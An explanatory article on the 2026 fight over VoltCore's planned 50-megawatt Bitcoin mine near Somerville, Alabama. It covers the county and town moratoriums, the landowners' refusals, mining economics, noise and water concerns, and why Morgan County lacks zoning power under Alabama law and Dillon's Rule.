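# The Bitcoin mine near Somerville, Alabama, and why two local moratoriums did not stop it

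## What happened near Somerville in 2026

Somerville is a town of fewer than 800 people in Morgan County, north Alabama. In 2026 a company called VoltCore set out to build a Bitcoin mine on a 15-acre plot off Union Road, outside the town limits. A Bitcoin mine is a building or yard of specialized computers that use large amounts of electricity to make repeated guesses, which earn new bitcoins (units of a digital currency) and fees. This one would draw 50 megawatts. Neighbors rejected the company's offers, and by June 30 both the county and the town had adopted a moratorium, a temporary official halt to a kind of development or to the permits for it, but the project continued. TechRadar's *Alabama town left powerless against massive new Bitcoin mining data center*, the fullest account of the dispute, dates from August 19. By then the developer had found a way to bring in utilities without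 the neighbors' permission.

Two local governments were involved, the Morgan County Commission and the Somerville town council. The commission is the elected body that governs the county. The minutes of one September meeting list a chairman, Ray Long, and four commissioners (Morgan County Commission, 2024). Long was still chairman in 2026 and usually spoke for the county about the mine. The town council, also elected, makes Somerville's local rules and serves alongside the mayor, Darren Tucker. The mine's plot off Union Road is outside the town limits, in an unincorporated area, which is county land that lies inside no city or town. Reporters often describe the mine as "in Somerville", as do people who live on Union Road.

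Much of the wider coverage of the case comes from outlets that retold stories by the local television station WAFF 48 and newspaper *The Decatur Daily*. The retellings differ on a few points, including how many people signed petitions.

### The meeting on June 12

VoltCore's representatives met privately with a group of homeowners on Friday, June 12. NBC Palm Springs' *Alabama Homeowners Turn Down Free Cash and Internet to Block Bitcoin Mining* (2026), published the next day, is the closest thing to a record of what they said. They told the homeowners that the mine would bring 20 to 30 local jobs and would not cause noise pollution, raise local power bills, or drain the municipal water supply.

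NBC Palm Springs paraphrased these assurances and quoted nobody from the company. TechRadar's report two months later included no comment from VoltCore either. The promises have therefore reached the public without the details needed to check them, such as a noise level at the property line or a daily volume of water.

The neighbors remained unconvinced after the meeting. Will and Lyndsey Hutson, who own a home there, pointed out that the road is narrow and not rated for heavy trucks, and they worried about the planned 75-foot high-voltage power lines. Other residents told NBC Palm Springs that they had left busier places such as Huntsville, the nearest large city, for the quiet of the country.

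In a Change.org petition, *Stop Bitcoin mining facility in Morgan County, AL*, residents also objected to a plant "running non-stop all year round" and to its hum and vibration. They wrote that the site lies close to the Stringer Watershed and that contamination could reach their drinking water. They also expected nearby houses to lose value. Their fears about noise directly contradict VoltCore's promises. The company also promised not to use too much water, but that did not address the fear of contamination. NBC Palm Springs reported no assurances from the company about trucks, tall power lines or house prices.

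Some of the alarm was about data centers elsewhere. 1819 News, an Alabama news site, ended its June story on the project with one in Memphis, Tennessee, where residents blame gas turbines for health problems, and another in Loudoun County, Virginia, whose constant hum had reportedly kept people awake. It did not describe either one as a Bitcoin mine. On June 25, Jackson (2026), in *7 Things*, a roundup on the site Yellowhammer News, quoted a woman who called a data center "a pest, a big ugly pest". Jackson identified the town only as a small one in north Alabama that was fighting a Bitcoin mining center. That description fits Somerville, though the item's summary does not name it.

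### Four landowners and a power line

VoltCore's difficulty in June was getting electricity to the plot. VoltCore and Joe Wheeler Electric, the local power utility, wanted to run large transmission lines across land belonging to four neighbors. They needed an easement from each, which is a right to use part of someone else's land for a set purpose. According to NBC Palm Springs, the developers offered each household cash, a year of free internet service and a natural gas line, and promised to restore the land after the work. The outlet put the cash at thousands of dollars but gave no exact figure.

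Two more residents, Preston Graham and Brock Wilson, said the offers had not changed their minds and that the neighbors were united against the project. NBC Palm Springs did not make clear whether they or the Hutsons were among the four whose signatures the company needed.

For a few weeks, the project seemed to depend entirely on those four signatures. Long told WAFF, in remarks that 1819 News repeated, that the commission could not keep the mine out and that the only thing likely to do so was "for those landowners to continue to hold out and not give in". He added that he did not think data centers belonged in residential areas. Although he headed the county government and publicly opposed the project, he could do no more than encourage the four landowners to keep refusing money. 1819 News concluded that the data center could not be built if the landowners denied the request.

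All four did refuse, as TechRadar reported in August. The conclusion turned out to be too simple.

### Petitions and two moratoriums

Residents also asked the county commission for protection. They collected 450 signatures, and the commission then voted unanimously for a 12-month moratorium, according to TechRadar, which did not date the vote. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, drawing on WAFF's reporting, wrote in *Egy jogi kiskapu miatt hiába tiltakoznak a helyiek egy óriási Bitcoin-bánya ellen* that in June the county suspended permitting for new data centers and cryptocurrency mines for a year. The vote probably came in the second half of the month, since on June 13 NBC Palm Springs was still describing neighbors who wanted the commission to act.

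Residents had gathered 450 names before the commission voted, but other petition counts differ widely. In mid-August, Tom's Hardware's *Alabama residents left powerless to stop massive Bitcoin mining data center* mentioned several petitions and put the largest at about 2,000 names. The Change.org petition about the watershed showed 139 at one point, and a second one there, *SAY NO TO DATA CENTER IN SOMERVILLE ALABAMA*, showed 36. These numbers need not conflict, since they come from different petitions or different dates. But none of them measures opinion in the town. Two thousand is more than twice Somerville's population, so a good many of those signers must live elsewhere, and anyone with an internet connection can sign a petition on Change.org.

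The petitioners wanted different things. Those worried about the watershed asked members of the county commission to consider "alternative, less intrusive sites" or better technology, which would still allow a mine somewhere else. The smaller petition, addressed to Governor Kay Ivey as well as to commissioners, opposed any data center in Somerville or similar communities across north Alabama.

Long called the commission's resolution a "message", according to TechRadar. Asked what tools the county had left, he said it could tell the company, "We really wish you wouldn't do it." In the longer version of the remark in Tom's Hardware, Long said "there's no laws at all in Morgan County in rural areas" and that the county had no zoning, the rules that divide land into districts and set which uses are allowed in each. Morgan County has no zoning in its unincorporated areas because the state has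 never given it the power to create any.

The town council followed with an 18-month moratorium on June 30. Unlike the county, the town had the legal power to adopt zoning, but it had never done so. Mayor Tucker told *The Decatur Daily* that he had urged the council for years to pass zoning and that every attempt had failed. He said nothing would have stopped a data center company from buying land within the town's own limits and building on it. The moratorium was meant to give the council time to write the rules it lacked. According to TechRadar, the town still planned after the vote to ask the Alabama League of Municipalities, the association of the state's cities and towns, whether a town without zoning can legally keep a data center out.

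The town's moratorium applies only within its jurisdiction, as PCWPlus noted, and the plot off Union Road is outside it. The council was protecting Somerville against future projects of this kind.

The coverage quotes little of either measure's wording, so it is unclear whether the county meant its halt to cover a project already under way. It is also unclear which permits the county was suspending, since it had no zoning permits to withhold. If each moratorium runs from the month of its adoption, the county's lapses in June 2027 and the town's at the end of 2027.

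### Who owns the plot

People who wanted to argue with the developer had trouble finding out who it was. The company's representatives used the name VoltCore at the June meeting, but VoltCore did not buy the land. TechRadar traced the 15 acres to a Texas company, Sovereign Global Solutions Inc., which bought the parcel and later transferred it to an Alabama company, Sovereign Gazelle LLC. (An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common legal form that shields the owners' personal property from the business's debts.) Another LLC, named Project Avalanche, was formed on August 4, and TechRadar linked it to the mine as well. The article describes a developer with three corporate identities but names four companies, counting VoltCore. It does not explain how the four are related, or which of them would own the computers or sign the electricity contract.

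This is not improper by itself, since developers often set up a separate company for each project or piece of land. The neighbors complained that they could not reach anyone. They reportedly failed to reach the listed agent for the two Sovereign companies, the person a company names to the state to receive its official papers. They also found that a phone number and an email address did not work. These seem to have been VoltCore's, though TechRadar's sentence is ambiguous. An agent who cannot be found is a practical problem for people considering a lawsuit, because the agent is ordinarily the person who receives it.

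By mid-August residents had opened a GoFundMe campaign to hire a lawyer, according to Tom's Hardware. PCWPlus reported that they were also raising money for environmental studies and planning more protests.

### August, and the way around the landowners

In August, utility companies' markings appeared around Union Road. PCWPlus reported that they were preparations for water, gas and AT&T (telephone and internet) lines. Long had hoped in June that four landowners' refusal to let lines cross their property would be enough, but for water, gas and telephone service the developer had turned to the public right-of-way, the strip of land along a public road where utilities may be allowed to lay lines. County officials said they could not lawfully prevent this, just as they could not prevent the mine.

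It is less clear whether they were enough to delay the electricity supply. The easements that VoltCore wanted in June were for high-voltage transmission lines. The list in PCWPlus does not include a power line, and TechRadar referred more loosely to the developer "routing utilities" through the right-of-way. Neither outlet reported that Joe Wheeler Electric had settled on a route for the lines or agreed to supply the full 50 megawatts. This is a large gap in the reporting because a Bitcoin mine needs electricity, though it can run without a gas connection.

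TechRadar also describes the project's size in two ways, as a data center spanning 15 acres and as a 10-acre facility on a 15-acre parcel. It seems likelier that VoltCore meant to build on only 10 of the 15 acres.

The August reports describe preparation for the mine, although Tom's Hardware wrote on August 13 that it "is going ahead", which could give the impression that builders were already at work. PCWPlus used the word "preparation" on August 16, and on August 19 TechRadar still wrote of pouring concrete as a future step.

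As of early December 2026, no known news report described a construction start, a lawsuit by either side, or a withdrawal by VoltCore. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. The county has no zoning, so a developer needs no zoning hearing before building, and work could begin on private land without the public notice that usually brings reporters. In the latest dated account of the project, published by TechRadar on August 19, the markings were on the ground and the four landowners were still refusing.

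## What a 50-megawatt Bitcoin mine is and does

Thousands of computers, rather than a central bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts by holding copies of a single ledger, the blockchain. Mining is the contest that decides who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block.

A miner gathers recent transactions into a block and attaches a number it chooses. Its machine runs the block through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a long number nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result is above a target, the machine changes the attached number and tries again. If it is at or below the target, the miner wins, and other computers can check the answer almost instantly. A report on a North Carolina mine, carried by the Oregon station KTVZ, compared the work to a computer game with "billion-sided dice".

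The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the block's transaction fees. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), fees added only 0.61% to the new coins in late November. Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin software resets the target so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average. Before November 27, miners had been finding one every 9 minutes and 18 seconds, so the software made guessing 7.61% harder. A block now takes about 620 billion trillion guesses.

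Because of this reset, adding machines increases bitcoin production only briefly. Miners together earn about 450 new coins a day, and each can expect a share in proportion to its guesses. If they all doubled their machines, they would earn the same number of coins but pay twice as much for electricity. So miners compete mainly on the cost of a guess, and most of the running cost is electricity. Because their product travels over the internet, they don't need customers nearby and can use a rural site if enough cheap power can reach it.

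Russellville, in northwest Alabama, already has such a mine. Synergy South keeps its computers in storage containers on land leased from the city's electricity board, and it favors late-night and early-morning hours, when power costs less. *Alabama Legislature remains supportive of digital data centers*, in the Franklin Free Press, named low off-peak rates and suitable rural sites as the state's main attractions for miners.

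### What 50 megawatts would use and earn

A megawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity. A mine drawing 50 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. If an Alabama home uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours a year, VoltCore's mine would use as much electricity as about 31,000 homes, while Somerville probably has around 300.

Published estimates of how many homes a mine's electricity could power vary a lot. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the 2,717 megawatts used by Texas mines could power roughly 680,000 homes, or about 250 per megawatt. At that ratio, the Somerville mine's 50 megawatts would power only 12,500 homes. Cherokee Scout, a newspaper in western North Carolina, used 500 homes per megawatt for a mine in its area. Under the Texas ratio, each home gets 4 kilowatts around the clock, or 35 megawatt-hours a year. Few homes use that much, though many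 draw 4 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, so the ratio fits peak demand better than yearly use.

Estimating the mine's income takes more assumptions. This estimate assumes that all 50 megawatts reach the mining machines, that the machines never stop, and that they use 20 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). Fifty megawatts is 50 million joules per second, enough for 2.5 million terahashes, or 2.5 exahashes, per second.

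BTC Mining Markets put the whole network at 1,038.6 exahashes per second from November 27, so the mine would have about 0.24% of the network's computing power. That share of the 450 new coins issued each day is 1.08 bitcoins, or 1.09 with fees. Bitcoin was at $43,230 on the evening of December 5, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026), so the mine would take in about $47,000 a day. On its own, it would win a block about once every three days and sometimes go much longer without one, which is why miners join pools that even out the payments for a fee.

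The same mine would use 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day. At five cents each, the power would cost $60,000, and the owner would lose $13,000 a day before paying staff.

The same calculation would have given a very different result a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) reported daily revenue of $33,095 for each exahash per second in the week to November 2. By December 6 that had fallen to $19,040, a record low, according to Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026). Belov also compared Bitmain's efficient S21 XP with its older S19K Pro. The table applies both revenue figures to a 50-megawatt mine filled with either model, or with machines at the 20 joules assumed above.

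| Machines | Exahashes per second | Revenue a day, early November | Revenue a day, December 6 | Highest power price covered on December 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S21 XP (13.5 joules per terahash) | 3.70 | $122,600 | $70,500 | 5.9 cents per kWh |
| 20 joules per terahash | 2.50 | $82,700 | $47,600 | 4.0 cents per kWh |
| S19K Pro (23 joules per terahash) | 2.17 | $71,900 | $41,400 | about 3.5 cents per kWh |

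These figures leave out pool fees, extra cooling, repairs and the price of the machines. Belov cited an estimate that the next reset would make guessing 6.59% easier. That would raise each machine's earnings by about 7%, which is still too little for the middle row to break even at five cents.

Coverage of the Somerville project doesn't say which machines VoltCore would use or what it would pay for power, so it is impossible to say whether the mine would make money. But a developer deciding in December whether to start building would have to consider that mining revenue had fallen by more than 40% in five weeks. If the slump lasts, it could delay the mine more effectively than either moratorium.

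### A mine and an AI data center

A Bitcoin mine differs from an AI or cloud data center in ways that matter to the people living beside it, though reporters often call the Somerville project a data center.

Bitcoin miners use chips that are built for a single calculation and cannot train or run an AI model. AI companies mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many kinds of calculation. Closely packed GPUs also need more elaborate cooling than the fans that blow outside air through a typical mine.

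A mine can also stop at almost any moment. Each guess is independent of the one before, so an operator who switches off for an hour loses only that hour's income. A mine therefore has little need for backup generators, and it can shut down when a utility is short of power. AI and cloud data centers usually have backup supplies because their customers expect continuous service. Miners are not obliged to shut down, however, and they earn nothing while their machines are idle, so a utility that wants to count on a shutdown needs it in the contract.

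A site can change a lot when it switches from mining to AI. Core Scientific ran a 104-megawatt mine in a former thread factory in Marble, North Carolina, and is converting it for AI. Myers reported for Blue Ridge Public Radio that the company's site plan included more than 170 diesel generators (also published by Public Radio East, 2026). Marble is in Cherokee County, which, like Morgan County, has no zoning outside its towns. Ben Adams, a county commissioner who had campaigned against crypto mines, complained that "we were kind of snookered into this AI".

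Digihost bought a site in Columbiana, Alabama, south of Birmingham, in 2022 and mined Bitcoin there. It later announced a plan to convert the mine into a 55-megawatt data center, according to TheEnergyMag's *Digihost Repurposes Alabama Bitcoin Mine for HPC and AI Hosting*. The data center would be certified as Tier 3, meaning crews can service the power and cooling equipment without shutting down the computers. The conversion would cost $8 million per megawatt, or $440 million in total, which was about four times the company's stock market value.

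The company, since renamed Digi Power X, stopped mining at the Alabama site during 2025, according to its March release (Digi Power X, 2026). In May the site had a tenant, the AI chipmaker Cerebras, which had agreed to take 40 megawatts for ten years in a deal that Digi Power X (2026) valued at about $1.1 billion. The center was still under development, according to *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026). The 40 megawatts are for the computers alone, so if the site's total is still 55 megawatts, more than a quarter of its power capacity is for cooling, other equipment or reserve.

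The Cerebras contract is worth $2.75 million a year for each megawatt of computers. The mine in the worked example would bring in about $345,000 per megawatt at December's prices, an eighth as much, and a little over a fifth as much at early November's prices. The comparison is rough, because a miner must buy machines and electricity out of that income, while a landlord like Digi Power X spends far more on the building. Still, the gap explains why miners want to convert. *Meet "Captain Keel," the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026) profiles Ben Gagnon, who decided in late 2023 that the most valuable asset of his mining company, Bitfarms, was its power supply.

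At Columbiana, the site stayed the same but the business inside it changed. If VoltCore obtains a 50-megawatt connection, it or a later owner might value the connection more than the mine. There is no known report that VoltCore plans such a change. But its assurances in June concerned a Bitcoin mine, and neighbors would need new assurances for an AI center with generators and different cooling.

### Noise

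VoltCore told the neighbors that its mine would not cause noise pollution. Fan noise at other mines has drawn complaints for years, though measured noise levels vary widely.

One of the best-known cases involved a small mine near Murphy, North Carolina. The Cherokee Scout reported that it consisted of five shipping containers of computers and fans on three acres. It was about 500 feet from Mike Lugiewicz's front door, according to Fox News' *North Carolina crypto mine driving residents out of rural town*. Jennifer Lugiewicz told county commissioners that the noise outside the door was about 65 decibels, a little louder than conversation. KTVZ reported that meters in the family's yard showed between 55 and 85 decibels, depending on the weather.

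Single readings like these may have been taken at an unusually loud or quiet moment. The *Washington Post* measured the noise at Murphy for three weeks and found levels above 60 decibels on nearby properties more than 30% of the time, according to a summary in *Driven from their home, determined to fight*, by the environmental advocacy group EWG.

The mine near Granbury, Texas, has nearly 60,000 computers. At the power ratings of Belov's two machines, they would draw roughly 165 to 220 megawatts, three or four times VoltCore's figure. Some mobile homes stand less than 100 yards from the mine. A county-funded study in October 2024 found about 60 decibels close to the mine and 35 to 53 in neighborhoods within a mile, The Texas Tribune reported. The consultants could not confirm that the mine was running normally at the time, so it may usually be louder.

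Other figures for Granbury are higher. Residents have recorded levels just below 85 decibels. An analysis cited on the mine's website gave 63 to 78, according to the Dallas Observer. MARA, which owns the mine, replied that the county's study had found it well within legal limits.

Part of the disagreement may come from when and how people measure the noise. Hood County News (2024) described a survey at the mine that used 15-minute averages from 11 sites, all taken between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., so it could not show how loud the mine is at night. The survey also used A-weighted decibels, which follow the sensitivity of the human ear and so give little weight to low-pitched sound, while C-weighted decibels count more of it. In Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Commissioners Tackle Bitcoin Mine Noise*, resident Danny Lakey blamed the low-frequency noise for illness. People near the mine have reported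 vertigo, migraines and high blood pressure, but sound readings alone cannot establish what caused them.

In open air, noise from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the 65 decibels at the Lugiewicz door would drop to 59 at 1,000 feet and about 45 at a mile. Hills and wind can change these figures considerably. A steady 45-decibel hum would go unnoticed on a city street but would be easy to hear on a quiet rural night, when the background level can be nearer 30.

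People near a mine in Limestone, Tennessee, described this kind of unevenness to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Some heard the mine from as far as five miles away. A woman who lived about a mile from it said the noise had never bothered her much, and that she could not hear it at all after the company put up sound barriers.

The design of a mine seems to matter at least as much as its size. Cherokee Scout wrote that the 104-megawatt mine at Marble, mostly inside an old factory, had a reputation for being less obtrusive than the smaller open-air mines nearby. At Granbury, MARA built a 24-foot wall and replaced 67% of its fans with immersion cooling, in which the computers sit in liquid, but residents told The Texas Tribune that this had done little to help.

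VoltCore could therefore build a fairly quiet mine, but no design in the public record shows that it would. A useful promise would set a maximum noise level at the nearest houses at night, on both decibel scales. The existing noise evidence is also weaker than the number of readings suggests, because it comes from consultants, journalists and residents with meters rather than from peer-reviewed studies.

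### Water, emissions and power bills

A mine's water use depends on how it gets rid of heat. Fans that blow outside air over the machines need almost no water. Immersion cooling recirculates the same liquid, but the heat still has to leave the building. Dry radiators can release it without using water, while cooling towers evaporate water.

Evaporative cooling could consume at most about 475,000 gallons of water a day. Nearly all the electricity that enters a mine becomes heat, and evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules, so removing 50 megawatts of heat entirely this way would take about 21 kilograms of water a second. VoltCore's promise not to drain the municipal supply is therefore quite believable if the mine is cooled by fans, but much less so if it relies on cooling towers. The company's choice of cooling is not public, and the water line that utility companies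 marked out in August does not reveal it, because even a fan-cooled mine needs water for toilets.

The plant manager at Marble said the converted site needed more water and sewer service only for its larger staff, Cherokee Scout reported. Myers later found that three wells on the site were supplying most of its water. Neither report gives a daily volume, and both concern the AI conversion, so they are of little help in estimating an ordinary mine's water use.

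A mine that runs on grid power causes most of its emissions at distant power plants. A modern gas plant releases around 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant releases about a tonne. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants release almost none while running. The mine's 438,000 megawatt-hours a year would cause about 175,000 tonnes of emissions if the extra power all came from gas, and about 438,000 if it all came from coal. The actual figure depends on which plants would increase output to supply the mine, and their mix may differ from the grid's average. If VoltCore burned gas on its own land to make electricity, some of the pollution would be local, but there are no known reports that it intends to.

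VoltCore also said that the mine would not raise local power bills. The Franklin Free Press reported that Synergy South helps the local utility in Russellville by buying power when demand is low. A mine that ran around the clock would also buy power when demand is highest. Myers reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that sells wholesale power to local utilities in the region, was planning new transmission lines to meet demand from data centers, which could in theory raise everyone's bills. One 50-megawatt mine would be a small part of that demand. Its effect on bills near Somerville would depend on when it ran and who paid for its lines.

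### Jobs and taxes

VoltCore's most believable claim is its promise of 20 to 30 jobs, reported by NBC Palm Springs. That is about one job for every two megawatts. The Greenidge Bitcoin mine in New York employed 48 people full-time in 2022, according to the German broadcaster DW, though Greenidge also needs workers for its own power plant.

AI and other computing centers do not clearly employ more people for the power they use. *Core Scientific Plans Auburn, Alabama, Data Center Operations* (Area Development, 2025) reports that a 16-megawatt project was expected to create at least nine jobs, about as many per megawatt as VoltCore's. The Oklahoma Department of Commerce published a higher projection of 150 jobs for a 100-megawatt center in Muskogee, but it described the center as "supporting" those jobs, which can include jobs at other businesses.

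Industry totals can make mining look like a much larger employer. The Texas Tribune reported that a Core Scientific executive said the industry employed 12,000 people in Texas. Mines there used 2,717 megawatts in 2023, which works out to more than four jobs per megawatt. At that rate, the Somerville mine would employ about 220 people, about ten times as many as VoltCore promised. The Texas total probably includes construction workers, suppliers or office staff, few of whom would work near a mine in Morgan County.

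Tax payments from the Marble mine give a rough idea of what a 50-megawatt mine might pay. Core Scientific paid Cherokee County about $362,000 in 2023, according to Cherokee Scout's figures, and the county received $268,000 from the site in 2024, the last full year of mining, according to Myers. Scaled down from 104 megawatts to 50, those amounts would be about $174,000 and $129,000 a year. Morgan County could not count on either amount, because Alabama's tax rules differ from North Carolina's and mining machines lose value quickly as newer models replace them.

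## Who may control land use: the state, the county and the town

VoltCore did not have to defend its promises about noise, water and jobs before any public body that could refuse it permission to build. It probably would have in a place with zoning. In Limestone County, across the Tennessee River from Morgan County, Section 45-42-260 of the Alabama Code (2021) allows the county commission to zone land by drawing business, industrial and residential districts and controlling the "kind, character, and use" of the structures in each.

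Zoning can ban a use from a district completely. The owner of a plot zoned for single-family houses cannot put a Bitcoin mine there, even a quiet one. Most other land rules control how people build rather than what they build. Building codes set standards for structures and wiring. Subdivision rules cover the roads and drains that serve new lots when an owner splits a tract. Health rules cover matters such as sewage. A developer who meets these standards can go ahead even if every neighbor objects. Floodplain rules can restrict how land is used as well as the height of a floor, but they apply only to land that is likely to flood.

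In *Data Center Dilemma* (2026), a report by the Birmingham public radio station WBHM, Blake Hudson, the dean of Samford University's law school, said that states hold the authority over land use and that most delegate much of it to local governments. Alabama has delegated broad authority to its cities and towns, but most of its counties have no zoning authority. No state agency zones land in those counties either, so on most unincorporated land no government body decides whether a data center belongs there. The Public Service Commission, which regulates some of the state's utilities, has told the public that it has no jurisdiction over where data centers go, according to Alabama Daily News' *New resolution says county commissions don't want specific power to regulate data*.

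### An Iowa rule from 1868

Reporters usually attribute the county's weakness to Dillon's Rule, the doctrine that a local government has only the powers the state has granted it. It is named for John F. Dillon, chief justice of the Iowa Supreme Court, who stated it in 1868 in *Merriam v. Moody's Executors*. Dillon wrote that a city has the powers the state expressly grants, those that necessarily follow from them, and those essential to the city's declared purposes, "not simply convenient, but indispensable". If there is fair doubt about whether a power exists, the court must decide that it does not.

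The case shows how strict this is. A city had the power to "levy and collect" a special tax on lots to pay for work on the street in front of them. When the tax on one lot went unpaid, the city sold the lot, and the buyer later went to court with the tax deed as proof of ownership. Dillon held that the deed had not transferred the land. The city could have sued for the money, so it did not need to sell property to collect the tax. The legislature had also expressly allowed sales for other city taxes, which suggested that it had left the power out here on purpose.

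That reasoning is a problem for Morgan County. Alabama's legislature has expressly given zoning power to towns and several counties, so a court would probably conclude that it left out the other counties deliberately.

Earlier in 1868, in *City of Clinton v. Cedar Rapids & Missouri River R.R.*, Dillon had dealt with a city's attempt to keep out an unwanted project. The council of Clinton, Iowa, refused to let a railroad company lay track along the city's streets. The state legislature had authorized the line, and the city lost. Dillon called cities "the mere tenants at will of the legislature", which could abolish all of them with a single act.

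But Dillon also thought Clinton would have been right if its charter had been the only law on the subject, because the charter gave the council control of the streets. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government can be quite powerful if the legislature grants it the powers. Virginia's courts follow the rule too, but Loudoun County has zoning because the legislature allows counties to zone. Dillon's Rule is therefore only part of the reason Morgan County cannot stop a mine, which also depends on what powers Alabama's legislature has and hasn't granted.

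### Is the rule in Alabama's constitution?

Alabama's Supreme Court applied the same principle to counties in *Corning v. Patton* in 1938, writing that the acts of a county commission "must be expressly authorized or necessarily implied". The Alabama Law Institute's *Handbook for Alabama County Commissioners* (2024) quotes that line and says that commissioners cannot act without specific authority from the legislature, though its preface cautions against treating the handbook as an authoritative statement of the law. The handbook lists three sources of county power: the constitution, the general laws of the state, and local acts, which are state laws that apply to one named county or town.

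Dillon's Rule is a court doctrine a generation older than Alabama's 1901 constitution. Neither that constitution nor the official recompilation that replaced it in 2022 states the rule, so TechRadar was not quite right to describe it as "a principle written into its 1901 constitution".

The constitution does, however, help give the rule its force. It places the state's legislative power in the legislature and contains no general grant of power to counties, as Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Home Rule* points out. It also restricts county taxes, debts and bonds. According to the Alabama Law Institute, the constitution's drafters purposely kept counties from exercising "home rule" powers, or powers to run their own affairs, over matters such as taxation and land use. The Fair Ballot Commission (2016), a state body that explains ballot measures to voters, wrote that the constitution gives local government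 "very little legislative authority".

Because the state constitution doesn't bar counties from zoning, the legislature can grant Morgan County the power by an ordinary local act, as it has for other counties, without a constitutional amendment. Section 106 of the constitution requires the act's sponsors to publish the proposal in a local newspaper for four weeks before they introduce it.

Amendment 4, which Alabama voters approved in 2016, is the one constitutional provision that explicitly mentions private land. It lets county commissions run certain programs without first asking the legislature. ACCR, a group that campaigns for constitutional reform, celebrated the result in *Limited Home Rule Established!*. Vote Smart's *Statewide Amendment 4* lists the subjects as county personnel, litter on roads and public property, public transportation, road safety and emergency assistance, none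 of which covers a private industrial site.

The amendment also rules out any reading that would let a commission infringe on a citizen's use of private property or a business's rights in its property, according to text published by the Alabama Legislature. VoltCore and the companies that have owned the plot are businesses, so the county could not use Amendment 4 against them. This limit applies only to powers a county claims under the amendment, so it would not cancel zoning power granted by a local act.

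### The argument that the county is powerless

County officials and reporters have mostly stated the conclusion without the steps. Written out, the argument goes like this:

- A county has only the powers that the state has granted it.
- The state has not granted Morgan County the power to zone.
- Stopping a lawful use of private land is an exercise of the zoning power.
- Morgan County therefore cannot stop the mine.

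Counties have only the powers granted to them. *Corning* supports this, as does a later decision that deals directly with zoning, *Bailey v. Shelby County*. Justice Almon (1987) wrote for the Alabama Supreme Court that neither counties nor towns have an inherent power to zone, but that the legislature may delegate it to them. A county that adopted a zoning map without such a delegation would very likely lose if a landowner challenged it in court.

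The other two claims are imprecise. Every Alabama county has limited zoning power, and in at least one case the legislature has let counties reject a land use without any zoning.

### Which counties may zone

In 1987, Almon knew of only two counties to which the legislature had delegated zoning: Jefferson, which contains Birmingham, and Shelby, just south of it. The list has grown since; the Alabama Law Institute also names Baldwin and Russell counties as examples, and the Code contains others. Section 45-44-260.09 of the Alabama Code (2026) allows a planning commission in Macon County to draw districts with the county commission's approval. A Fayette County law, Section 45-29-90.11 of the Alabama Code (2023), is much narrower and gives zoning power to the board of a development authority within one "management area". The table is not a complete list.

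| County | Law | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Act 344 of 1947, among others | County zoning |
| Shelby | Act 816 of 1965, re-enacted in 1982 | Zoning outside towns, after a vote in the district concerned |
| Baldwin | Act 91-719 | A county planning and zoning commission |
| Russell | Act 95-573 | A county planning commission |
| Limestone | Act 99-179 | Zoning by the county commission of any land outside towns |
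| Macon | Section 45-44-260.09 | Zoning by a planning commission, with the county commission's approval |
| Fayette | Section 45-29-90.11 | Zoning by a special authority in one area |

Limestone County is the most useful comparison because it is next door and its law is short. The commission may zone any territory outside the towns "at its discretion", and it can ask the circuit court for an order against anyone who breaks the rules. The one large exception is farm and forest land that the county taxes at its current use value, which must stay in an agricultural and forest district. With the same law, Morgan County could have put the land along Union Road in a residential district before VoltCore arrived. However, the law does not require Limestone's commissioners to zone anything, so it protects residents only if the commission uses it.

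In Shelby County, one local act failed in court, but its replacement quickly led to binding zoning rules. The Supreme Court struck down the county's 1965 act in 1982 because the legislature had passed a different version from the one published beforehand. The legislature enacted a replacement on July 8, 1982. The county's planning commission adopted a zoning ordinance on August 16, and voters in one district, Beat 12, accepted it on September 7. The process took two months from the new law, though Shelby had a head start because its planners could reuse an existing map.

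Shelby residents might have regretted the limits of their law in a dispute like Somerville's. The law protected utilities' right to build structures they reasonably needed for public service, so zoning might have stopped a mine but not necessarily a power line. It also barred the planning commission from restricting land used for mining, quarrying or extracting coal, limestone "or other minerals". A Bitcoin mine extracts no minerals, so its developer could hardly claim that exemption.

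PCWPlus reported that Alabama law reserves special planning powers for counties with at least 600,000 residents, while Morgan County had about 126,000 by a 2025 estimate. The threshold appears in Section 11-52-30 of the Alabama Code (2006), which gives the planning and zoning commission in a county of that size authority over subdivisions outside the towns and lets the county commission set standards for streets, sewers and drains there. Only Jefferson County is large enough. Legislatures sometimes use a population figure to make a law apply to one place without naming it, and this looks like an example.

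But a county can zone with fewer than 600,000 people. Limestone County had about 104,000 at the 2020 census, fewer than Morgan, and Russell County had far fewer still. The legislature could allow zoning in Morgan County at its current size by passing a local act. The reported threshold is accurate, but it is a poor explanation of why Morgan County has no zoning.

The evidence that Morgan County has no local act comes mainly from Long and reporters. Such an act would normally appear in Title 45 of the Alabama Code, which collects local laws by county, but nobody in the dispute has pointed to one. Long's word carries some weight because he opposes the mine and would have every reason to use such a law.

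Even without a local act, Morgan County may zone some of its land. Section 11-19-16 of the Alabama Code (2020) lets any county commission divide its flood-prone areas into districts and set standards for building in them. Land is flood-prone under the law if experts expect water to cover it once in 100 years. On paper, this exception is so large that the American Planning Association's *Alabama Code* (2026), a guide to state planning laws, lists the flood chapter as the zoning law for Alabama's counties.

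This power would help the neighbors only if the plot, or the part VoltCore needs, floods that often. Residents have said the site is close to the Stringer Watershed, but a watershed is the land that drains into a stream, and most of it may never flood. A flood map could quickly show whether the site does. Even then, the county could use the power only to reduce flood damage, and a developer could often comply by moving or raising the equipment.

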